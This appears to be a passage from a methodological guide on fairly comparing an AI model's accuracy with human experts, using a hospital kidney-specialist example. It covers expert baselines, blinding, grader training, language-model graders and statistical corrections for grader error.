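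For the hospital's 40 questions, a sample would save little work, so the experts should review every question and also consider the three specialists' answers. If they checked only the ten questions the model got wrong, the specialists would benefit from any corrections to those ten references, but not from corrections to wrong references that the model had matched.

The reviewers should not know the model's score, how the grader marked each answer, or which answer came from the model. If they see the reference alongside the model's answer, they can work out the mark by checking whether the two match. They should therefore solve the question first and record their answer. Then they can look at the distinct answers from the reference, the model and the specialists, unlabelled and in random order, and say which are correct. If all the answers are the same, the researcher can add a plausible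 wrong one to hide the agreement.

Before the review starts, the researcher should write down:

- which defects make a question unusable, and which are harmless;
- when reviewers may repair a question and when they must remove it;
- who decides when two reviewers disagree;
- how to treat a question that turns out to have two right answers.

The same rules have to apply whether the model was marked right or wrong. If a question is repaired, the model and the specialists also need to answer it again, because their old answers were to different wording.

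The hospital should publish the score under the original references, the score after the audit, and the number of marks that changed in each direction. If the reviewers removed any questions, it should also publish a score that uses the original marks on the remaining questions. Suppose the model first scores 30 out of 40. The reviewers remove two questions it got wrong and one it got right, then find that another answer marked wrong was correct. The score is 30/40 (75%) at first, 29/37 (78%) after the removals and 30/37 (81%) after the correction. Readers can then see that about half of the six-point rise came from removing questions and half from correcting a mark.

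## Collecting expert answers to set against the model's

Once the hospital trusts its reference answers, it can ask its three kidney specialists to take the test. The researcher has to decide who answers which questions, how long they get, what they may look up and how to combine their scores. Each choice can change the expert baseline by more than the four-point gap between the model and the average specialist.

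Reports that include a human baseline often omit these choices. For *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, 28 didn't include the number of people who took the test, and just one included a time limit. Researchers who left out these details may still have controlled the conditions carefully, but readers can't tell from the reports.

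Kang and colleagues then measured how much test conditions affect human scores, using ordinary participants rather than experts. When a picture appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, participants got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Thirteen of 20 models beat the lower score, but only six beat the higher one. The researchers recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit as the standard, partly because these conditions best match how models take such tests.

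### Who counts as an expert for each question

A specialist in kidney transplants may be less sure about dialysis. Suppose the hospital's questions divide evenly among three subfields, and each specialist gets 90% right in their own subfield and 75% in the other two. If every specialist answers every question, they average 80%. If they answer only questions from their own subfields, they average 90%. A model that gets 85% right would score above the first average but below the second.

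The 80% is a fair baseline if doctors' questions currently go to whichever specialist is on duty. If the hospital instead sends each question to the right subspecialist, the model should be compared with the 90%.

For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge about viruses, experts answered questions within their own specialty. They got 21.1% of the text-only questions right, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model could double that score and still be wrong more than half the time, so beating the experts on this test wouldn't mean the model is reliable.

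For a related test on human pathogens, the report cites a score of 31% as better than the median expert biologist's. Each biologist answered a subset of questions matched to their field, and some subsets were probably harder than others. A fairer comparison would score the model on each biologist's subset and count how many biologists it beat.

People who call themselves experts may do no better than people who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who called themselves experts in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local student assistants got 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment site may not have made clear that "expertise" meant knowledge of linguistics. Researchers can ask for qualifications they can check, or set a few screening questions that aren't in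 the test. They should also publish what they asked for, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires.

Whether a model scores above or below doctors can also depend on the doctors' seniority. In *Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents*, senior pathologists scored 4.75 for accuracy and relevance, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 4.10, and doctors in training scored 2.87. The trainees scored 3.50 when they could do research first, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

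Sometimes the human answers don't come from experts. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds to an experiment that compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with answers from undergraduates. Outperforming undergraduates doesn't show that a model reasons better than a trained ethicist.

### How many experts

The hospital's own three specialists are enough if it only wants to compare the model with them. If it wants to know how the model compares with kidney specialists in general, those three are a sample from a large population.

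The three specialists scored 70%, 80% and 87.5%, an average of 79%. The standard deviation is 8.8 points, and dividing it by √3 gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. That makes the interval 79% plus or minus 22 points, which is too wide to be much use. With the same spread, it would be plus or minus 9 points for six specialists and about 6 points for ten.

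For radiology studies in which several doctors read the same scans, Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers as well as other cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* quotes this recommendation and used 17 readers.

A study can use more specialists without giving each one more work. Twelve specialists answering ten questions each would give the same 120 answers as three specialists answering all 40, and the average would depend less on any one person. But individual scores would be very noisy, and a specialist who happened to get ten hard questions would look worse than the others.

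### Time, tools and pay

A specialist with an hour and a textbook will usually do better than one answering between patients. If the hospital wants to compare the model with the advice its doctors get now, it should have specialists answer under ordinary working conditions. If it wants to know whether the model matches the best advice a specialist can give, it should give them plenty of time and the usual reference books.

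In the radiation oncology study by Dennstädt and colleagues, the clinicians could consult medical literature and search the internet, while the model answered without looking anything up. Letting clinicians look things up is reasonably close to how a colleague would answer an email, but it means the study doesn't compare what the clinicians and the model know from memory. The clinicians were not allowed to use generative AI. Without such a rule, some experts may paste the questions into a chatbot, and the study would partly compare one model with another.

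*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested both models and people without tools. Four people attempted each of 315 short problems with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without calculators, web search or AI. None of them had written or reviewed the problem, and the organisers recorded how long each person took. A reviewer then separated human mistakes from faulty questions.

The participants got 80.3% right. The organisers wanted problems that people find easy, so they dropped any that fewer than three of the four had solved. After further selection, 136 problems remained, and the participants had scored 90.8% on those. A new group would probably score lower, because the participants' own answers had helped decide which problems stayed.

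Giving experts and models the same limits doesn't always give them equal resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 AI researchers at designing experiments. Both had 40 hours of computing time on one chip, 120 hours overall and the same AI assistant to write the code. The researchers also got 4 to 16 paid hours of background reading, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The average human attempt cost $9,123, while an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the model might have done better still with as much money as the humans.

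Pay can affect how hard experts try. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers to predict which of two research ideas had worked better in published experiments. Each researcher received $50 for a topic with nine pairs on average, and spent about nine minutes on each pair. That comes to about $37 an hour, compared with the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for their experts' salaries.

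An expert paid a fixed fee earns more per hour by hurrying. A bonus for each right answer gives them a reason to take care. Wen and colleagues used a similar incentive for the students who checked the test questions, deducting $3 from a $5 payment when another student found a mistake. Experts, like models, may also have seen the answers before. Wen and colleagues asked their experts whether they had already read about the ideas, and excluded three answers from people who already knew both ideas.

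### Instructions, length and style

Dennstädt and colleagues asked clinicians to imagine a question from a colleague and answer in as much detail as they wanted. They told the model to be factual, helpful and very brief. The model's answers were still about twice as long, with a median of 36 words compared with 17 for the clinicians.

The model's longer answers may have helped it if graders valued explanation, or hurt it if they wanted a quick answer. The length probably also weakened the blinding. Graders correctly identified 78% of the clinicians' answers and 72% of the model's, and Dennstädt and colleagues suspect that graders recognized the model's answers by their length and different style.

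The hospital can avoid much of this by giving the specialists and the model the same instructions, for example: "Answer in 50 to 100 words. Give your recommendation, the main reason for it, and anything that would change it." The instructions should also state the grading criteria. If specialists aren't told that explanations count, one who knows the reason may still write only "halve the dose" and lose points to a model that explains its answer.

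The researcher should set a length for the answers before collecting them. Shortening them afterwards could remove a warning or a mistake, and the editor may know who wrote each answer.

### Answers written for another purpose

New expert answers cost money, so researchers sometimes use existing ones. In a famous early example, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered as volunteers on a Reddit forum and gave them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Health professionals compared the unlabelled answers and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

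The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when Ayers and colleagues considered only physicians' replies longer than the median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. That quarter started at only 62 words, so most of those replies were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's. Longer replies may also have come from physicians who took more care, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

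The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* collected several criticisms. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at Leeds, noted that physicians typically have to reply quickly. James Davenport of the University of Bath said that the physicians knew their answers were public and, in the published examples, did not try to show empathy. Mirella Lapata, who studies language processing at Edinburgh, argued that unless the study controlled for length, nobody could tell whether the evaluators had judged style or content.

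Nello Cristianini, an AI researcher at Bath, thought the comparison was fair in one respect, because the physicians and ChatGPT both had only the text of the question. But he added that answering from text alone is natural for a chatbot and not for a doctor.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) supports both the original result and the criticism. In the study, 1,454 members of the public rated answers to 65 of the same questions. They also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic than the physicians', by 3.25 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. Research assistants who didn't know the source of the answers rated how hurried each seemed, from 1 to 3. The physicians' answers averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11.

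The 2023 study therefore seems right about those forum replies. It is much weaker evidence about what a physician would write with more time, or for a patient they knew. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where the questions came from health professionals, physicians' answers contained better information, and ChatGPT's were three to eight times as likely to include a factual error. Those questions were also harder than the forum's, so the physicians' working conditions alone can't explain the difference between the two studies.

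Researchers still use forum replies as a baseline. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alongside Reddit replies marked as coming from physicians. On nine of ten criteria, at least 45% of the ratings of the Reddit replies were negative. The models are much newer than the one Ayers and colleagues tested, but the human baseline has the same weakness.

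A newspaper column is more polished than a forum reply, but its author also had a different purpose. In a 2025 study, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 ethical dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

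Appiah was writing for newspaper readers and presumably wasn't trying to score well with online raters on those qualities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, objected that people reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. Using ethicists as judges would meet part of that objection. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had online recruits, business students and a panel of ethics experts compare advice from the older GPT-4 with Appiah's, and found no significant difference in how useful it seemed.

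Both studies also rely on a single columnist. However many dilemmas they include, they can't show how a model compares with ethicists in general.

Old answers are a fair baseline when the claim is about those answers, for example that a chatbot would give forum users replies they like better than the ones they got. The hospital could use the written replies in its log to test whether the model improves on the advice its doctors received last year. To compare the model with what the specialists can do, the hospital needs new answers from them.

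### Average, best or majority

How far the model's 75% falls short of the specialists depends on how the researcher combines their three scores.

| Summary | Specialists' score | Model's shortfall | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79% | 4 points | Whichever specialist happens to answer |
| Best | 87.5% | 12.5 points | The top scorer on these 40 questions |
| Majority | About 89%, if their mistakes are unrelated | 14 points | A panel that votes on every question |

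The average fits the hospital's claim, because a doctor with a question normally gets one specialist's opinion. The researcher should still publish every specialist's score. In *Edustories* (2026), experts predicted how real classroom situations had turned out, and their accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 64.2%. The best model scored 58.0%, 0.7 points above the weakest expert and 6.2 points below the strongest. Readers told only that it was "within the range of experts" would not know that it was near the bottom.

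Individual results can also show differences in safety. Graders in the radiation oncology study marked eight of the model's 50 answers (16%) as potentially harmful, compared with 13% of the clinicians' answers overall. The three clinicians had four, seven and eight such answers, so the model had as many as the worst clinician and twice as many as the best.

**The best expert's score is partly luck.** Suppose three specialists each have a true accuracy of 80%. On 40 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest of the three will average about 85%. With ten equally good specialists, the highest will average about 90%. If the highest score is the baseline for the model, recruiting more experts raises that baseline even when the new experts are no better than the others.

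In a study by Wen and colleagues, an AI system got 64.4% of 45 predictions right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The researchers also reported a "ceiling" of 60.0%, which they calculated by taking the best of the five experts on each topic, chosen using the same questions. But five people guessing at random on a topic's nine two-way questions would produce a best score of about 69% on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence that any of the experts could do the task. With only 45 questions, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%.

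To find an expert who is good and not just lucky, a researcher can choose the top scorer on one set of questions and use that person's score on another set as the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task without a second test, but compared it with each model's average over six attempts. This made the baseline harder to beat, so it is more impressive that Opus 5.5 beat it. The model matched the experts' results with an estimated 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

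**A majority vote helps most when experts make different mistakes.** Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, describe how combining independent diagnoses can make them more accurate. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them changes little. A common formula for the effective number of independent experts is

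effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their answers.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 experts to predict which of two versions of a web page had attracted more customers in a real test. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.53. Using this as ρ gives 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.53) ≈ 1.8, which matches Dooskin's figure. The experts predicted the actual results no better than chance. They seem to have shared mistaken ideas about what makes a good web page, and a larger panel would probably have shared them too.

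A majority score also depends on the size of the panel and how ties are treated. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), panels sorted research proposals into four levels of quality. The majority of a junior panel was right 40.8% of the time, slightly ahead of a comparable expert panel's 39.7%. When the researchers drew junior panels the same size as the expert ones, the juniors' score fell to 36.1%. Tied votes didn't count, so the juniors' original score covers 103 proposals and the experts' only 68. Dropping ties may raise both panels' scores, because the proposals that split them were probably harder.

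### What ties do to a ranking

Researchers can also summarise the results by counting how often the model's answer ranks first or last. Dennstädt and colleagues found that the model's answer was at least as good as the clinicians' average on 27 of the 50 questions (54%). It was better than all three clinicians' answers on two questions (4%) and worse than all three on nine (18%).

If the model and the three clinicians were interchangeable and never tied, each would come first on 25% of the questions and last on 25%. The model was rarely the best, but it was also the worst on fewer than 25% of the questions. This is probably because graders used whole numbers from 1 to 5, so two or more of the four answers often had the same rating. When the model ties for first or last place, it counts as neither better nor worse than all three clinicians.

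For example, suppose every answer, whoever wrote it, has a 5% chance of being rated 1, a 10% chance of a 2, 25% of a 3, 45% of a 4 and 15% of a 5. The average would be 3.55, close to the averages in the study. The model comes first alone if it gets a 5 and none of the three clinicians does, with probability 0.15 × 0.85³ ≈ 9%. It also comes first alone if it gets a 4 and all three clinicians get 3 or less, which adds 0.45 × 0.40³ ≈ 3%. Lower ratings add almost nothing, so the total is about 12%. The same method gives the other figures in the last column.

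| Model's answer | Actual result | Interchangeable, without ties | Interchangeable, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than all three | 4% | 25% | 12% |
| Worse than all three | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| At least as good as the clinicians' average | 54% | About 50% | 60% |

The model came last about as often as expected (18%), once ties are allowed for. The 54% is slightly less than an equally good clinician would achieve, so it doesn't show a narrow win for the model. The model also came first on only two questions, when about six would be expected. A result that low would occur about one time in 20 by chance, so there is some evidence that the model rarely wrote an outstanding answer.

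The real number of ties may have been higher than in this example, because one physician rated all four answers to a question, and a strict or lenient physician would tend to give all four similar ratings. Fewer answers would then come first or last alone, which would make the model's two wins less surprising.

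## Grading the answers

The hospital now has 160 answers to grade, 40 from the model and 40 from each of the three specialists. If a grader wrongly accepts two of the model's answers, the model's score rises by five points, which is more than the four-point gap between the model and the average specialist. The researcher therefore needs a grading procedure that treats every answer alike and a way to find out how often the graders are wrong.

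### Hiding the source

The researcher should first remove anything that shows who wrote an answer. A model may refer to itself as an AI or use headings and bullet points, while a specialist may sign with initials or write "pt" for "patient". Someone who isn't grading can convert every answer to plain text and delete signatures and self-references, but shouldn't change anything else. Typing mistakes also reveal that a person wrote the answer, so it helps to ask the specialists to spell-check their answers before submitting them.

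Each grader should then get the 160 answers in a different random order. Graders get tired, and their standards drift. If the model's answers all came last, that drift would affect only the model's scores.

After the graders have finished, the researcher can ask them to guess the source of each answer. A grader who always guesses "specialist" will be right 75% of the time, so the overall share of correct guesses is a poor test of blinding. It is more useful to compare the share of the model's answers that graders attribute to the model with the share of the specialists' answers that they attribute to it. If blinding worked, the two shares should be about equal.

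Citations are harder to hide, because AI tools differ in how they cite and in which sources they use. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) therefore ran its comparison both with and without citations. It used 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty compared two answers, drawn at random from those of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answers appeared side by side in random order, with identical formatting. The 149 graders compared them on accuracy and four other qualities, using a five-point scale with "about equal" in the middle.

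About two-thirds of the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The planned main analysis used the text-only group, because citations might reveal which tool had written an answer. It measured each tool's "win difference", the percentage of comparisons the tool won minus the percentage it lost.

| Tool | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with citations |
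|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −9.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −15.3 |

OpenEvidence's lead grew by 11 points when physicians could see citations, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points if the two groups are independent. Some physicians may have recognised the tool, and others may have taken good sources as a sign of accuracy, perhaps rightly. The study can't separate these explanations, so the text-only result is safer to rely on, although it leaves out a feature that physicians would use in practice.

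Blinding may have been imperfect even without citations. Across both groups, physicians with an OpenEvidence account gave OpenEvidence a win difference of 33.8 for accuracy, compared with 22.6 from physicians without one. The account holders may have recognised its style or preferred the kind of answer they were used to. OpenEvidence also had a clear lead among the other physicians, so recognition probably doesn't explain the whole result.

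GPT-5.5 also did better on accuracy when it wrote the longer answer. Its win difference was +2.1 in those comparisons and −23.2 in the 83.4% of comparisons where its answer was shorter.

OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers are not affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which tool was which. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

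### Training the graders

Graders who don't know the source of an answer can still apply different standards. One may accept the right drug without a dose, and another may not. They should agree on how to grade such cases by using practice questions that don't count towards the result.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough version of this. Forty-seven volunteers rated ten AI models' answers to 62 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how faithfully each answer matched an expert-approved reference. The volunteers began with five practice questions, for which experts had already rated example answers covering the whole scale, and discussed these in a group. Each volunteer could start the real ratings only once at least 80% of their practice ratings agreed with the experts'.

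The order of the answers followed a Latin square, which puts each answer in each position equally often across the graders. Aledhari and colleagues also told the volunteers to rate no more than 60 answers in one session. The volunteers' ratings were consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84. This means that roughly 84% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or chance.

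High agreement doesn't show that the blinding worked, however. The volunteers had collected the answers themselves by pasting every question into every model's website. The rating sheets left out the models' names, but volunteers could have remembered some answers or recognised a model's style. Most of them used such models at least 40 times a week. A shared high opinion of certain models would have made their ratings agree more.

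Claude's and Gemini's answers were rated about 3 out of 5 on average, while the other eight models, including ChatGPT, all averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. Automatic measures of how closely the answers resembled the references barely distinguished the models and explained less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. Aledhari and colleagues conclude that people notice differences in quality that these measures miss. That may be right, since the measures are crude, but biased ratings would produce the same pattern. Bias would be much less of a concern if one group had collected the answers and another had rated them.

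Five practice questions from the unused part of the log would be enough for the hospital to start with. The practice answers should include borderline ones, because graders will already agree on the obvious ones.

### Two graders and a rule for disagreements

When only one person grades an answer, mistakes can go unnoticed, so at least two people should grade some of the same answers. Homan, Korn and colleagues point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that evaluations often treat human labels as a single authoritative standard, despite strong evidence that people are unreliable judges. At two minutes an answer, two graders could each mark all 160 of the hospital's answers in under six hours. In a larger study, both could mark a random fifth of the answers and divide the rest between them. If they often disagree on the shared part, the grading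 instructions need rewriting and the answers need grading again.

The researcher should also check what a study counts as agreement. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools* reports 74% to 77% agreement between physicians who rated the same pair of answers, but it counts ratings one step apart as agreeing. By that definition, two people choosing at random from five options would agree 52% of the time. The kappas were 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities rated and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

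The rule for settling disagreements between two graders can change the score a lot. Suppose each grader accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, their mistakes are unrelated, and the model is right 75% of the time.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders must accept the answer | 90% | 99% | 68% |
| One acceptance is enough | 99.8% | 81% | 80% |
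| A third, equally good grader decides | 99% | 97% | 75% |

The third grader is worth the extra time. They should see the answer and the reference, but not who gave which mark. The researcher should choose the rule before grading starts and keep the original marks so readers can see how often it applied.

### Matching rules

Automatic grading is cheaper. The three main options are a matching rule, a language model given the reference answer, and a language model without it.

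Matching rules work well for multiple-choice letters and for numbers with a stated unit. With free text, they accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. A rule that looks for "dialysis" will accept "dialysis is not needed", and a rule that looks for "halve the dose" will reject "reduce the dose by 50%". The physics audit found the same problem with equivalent formulas. Rules may also favour the model over the specialists, because a model is more likely to follow format instructions exactly. A specialist might write "half a tablet" where the rule expects a number of milligrams.

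A looser approach is to measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with the reference. This penalises paraphrases, and an answer with one wrong digit can still score almost perfectly. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested several similarity measures on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. For each measure, they picked the answer more similar to a correct reference and calculated how well these choices agreed with human judgments. ROUGE, a popular measure of shared wording, had a kappa of 0.26. Measures that compare meaning by turning texts into lists of numbers reached at most 0.38. Language models given the same references ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

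### A language model with a reference answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a language-model grader depends on its reference answer. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test, and 160 new questions on business and finance. Six models answered all 200, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers left out the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers with no reference, with one the grader had written itself, or with one that people had written or corrected.

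The results depended on whether the grader could answer the question itself. These are the kappas for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when it chose the more correct of two answers:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human reference | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o graded little better than chance when the reference was its own wrong answer. A human reference almost removed the difference between the two kinds of question. Human references also helped much weaker graders. When models marked answers one at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o with its own references (0.63 against 0.52).

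Grading was less accurate with a wrong reference than with none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with the human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references deliberately altered to be wrong. References taken from unrelated questions did not lower agreement overall (0.50), presumably because the graders ignored them. When the wrong reference was plausible, the graders mostly rejected correct answers, though they occasionally identified the mistake in the reference and accepted the answer.

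GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. Current models can answer far more questions than the models in this experiment could, so they will need help less often. But the problem is likely to return on tests whose questions were chosen to be hard.

### A language model without a reference answer

If nobody has written a reference answer, a language model can still rate an answer or choose the better of two. It then has to work out what is correct, and when it can't, it may judge by style and length instead.

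Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared a language model's choices with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts agreed with the model on which of two answers was better 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health; guessing would give 50%. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools* found that newer models still have trouble matching experts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the physicians' comparisons and generally agreed with them on the best tool, but ordered the others differently. Even the combined rankings of all three models had an average correlation of only −0.07 with the physicians'. That figure is imprecise because there were only four tools to rank, but it doesn't support replacing physicians with a panel of models.

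Other text in the prompt can also change the mark. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models rate the same answer twice, once alone and once alongside statements about the question from six named fictional people. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. The answer was the same both times, so any consistent change in the rating came from the statements.

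On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B rated answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two others did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. The reverse pattern may be due to contrast, since an average answer looks worse beside six good ones.

The experiment used invented statements, so it doesn't show exactly what would happen if a grader saw the kidney specialists' answers next to the model's. But it is a good reason to have a language model mark each answer in a separate conversation, unless the study is about preferences and needs a direct comparison. If the grader has to see other material, it should see the same material when marking the model's answers as when marking the experts'.

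Guerra and colleagues also checked whether the graders gave high scores to answers already known to be correct. Four small models rated such answers 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time without a reference, and 97.5% of the time when given the correct answer. The second task is very easy, since the answer and the reference were the same. The first result is more worrying, because about a quarter of the correct answers got a mediocre or poor rating. Researchers can run this check themselves by mixing answers known to be right or wrong with the real ones.

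### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If experts check enough of a grader's marks, the researcher can correct the score for its mistakes. This requires the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose experts mark 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a language model grades the same 100:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
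|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| **Wrong answers** | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The sensitivity is 49/50, or 98%, and the specificity is 40/50, or 80%. The grader then marks 1,000 new answers and accepts 80% of them. Those 80% include most of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

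true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60/0.78, or about 77%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

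The same grader can overrate one model and underrate another. In this example, it overrates any model whose true accuracy is below about 91%, because it accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. Above about 91%, models give so few wrong answers that the grader rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, so it underrates them. The measured gap between two models also shrinks to 78% of its true size, so a ten-point lead would look like 7.8 points.

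**A small validation sample makes the corrected rate imprecise.** If the 80% specificity came from the grader rejecting eight of ten wrong answers, its 95% interval would be about 49% to 94%. Putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 62% and 80%. With the 50 right and 50 wrong answers in the table, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 77% plus or minus 6 points, compared with plus or minus 3 if the grader's error rates were known exactly. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about 23 wrong ones, so the researcher may need to collect more wrong answers.

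Lee and colleagues give a corrected interval that includes the uncertainty from both the main sample and the validation sample. They simulated studies with 1,000 answers, 200 validation answers and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected score hardly ever contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Corrected intervals are wider, though. In a test on real votes between chatbots, those for the models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide.

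**The grader may make different errors on the model's answers and the experts'.** Suppose the model and the experts are both right 77% of the time, and the grader accepts 98% of right answers from either. It rejects 95% of the experts' wrong answers, which are short and blunt, but only 80% of the model's, which are fluent and confident. The model will then score about 80% and the experts about 77%. Correcting both scores with the same error rates would still leave the model falsely ahead, so the researcher should validate the grader separately on answers from each source. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach for long and short answers.

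### Two-stage grading

In a two-stage design, a language model grades every answer and experts grade a random sample. Suppose the language model accepts 80% of 1,000 answers. Experts grade 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and accept 78. The language model accepted 81 of the same 100, so its acceptance rate was three points too high, and the estimate for the whole set is 80% − 3 = 77%. If the experts and the language model disagreed on seven of the 100 answers, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 6 points. With the 100 expert grades alone, it would be plus or minus 8 points.

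Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert grades such a design needs. When every answer has the same chance of going to the experts, Kim's formula simplifies to

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

where N is the number of answers the language model grades, n is the number the experts grade, and n* is the number of expert grades that would give the same precision on their own. R² is the share of the variation in the experts' grades that the language model's grades can predict. It runs from 0 to 1.

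If R² is 0.7 and the language model grades 2,000 answers, the experts need to grade only 65 to match the precision of 200 expert grades. They would still need to grade at least 60 however many more answers the model graded.

The method saves grading only when there are extra questions. If N is 200, the formula gives n = 200, so the experts have to grade everything. If the hospital's experts graded only 20 of the model's 40 answers, with R² at 0.7, the result would be about as precise as 31 expert grades. Collecting more questions may not save time either, because a good language-model grader needs a reference answer for each one, and an expert takes longer to write a reference than to grade an answer. Checking references drafted by a model may be quicker. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human references once people had confirmed that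 the answers were correct, though such references may favour the model that wrote them. The hospital should have people grade all 160 answers.

R² can be much lower than the rate of agreement suggests. The grader with 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity would agree with the experts on 94% of the 1,000 answers, but its R² would be only about 0.68. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that R² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader's agreement with the true marks is at least 50% but no higher than the accuracy of the model it is grading. In that case, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of expert grades by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when strong models graded much weaker ones. A grader with a reliable reference answer can avoid this limit, because comparing two answers is easier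 than solving the problem.

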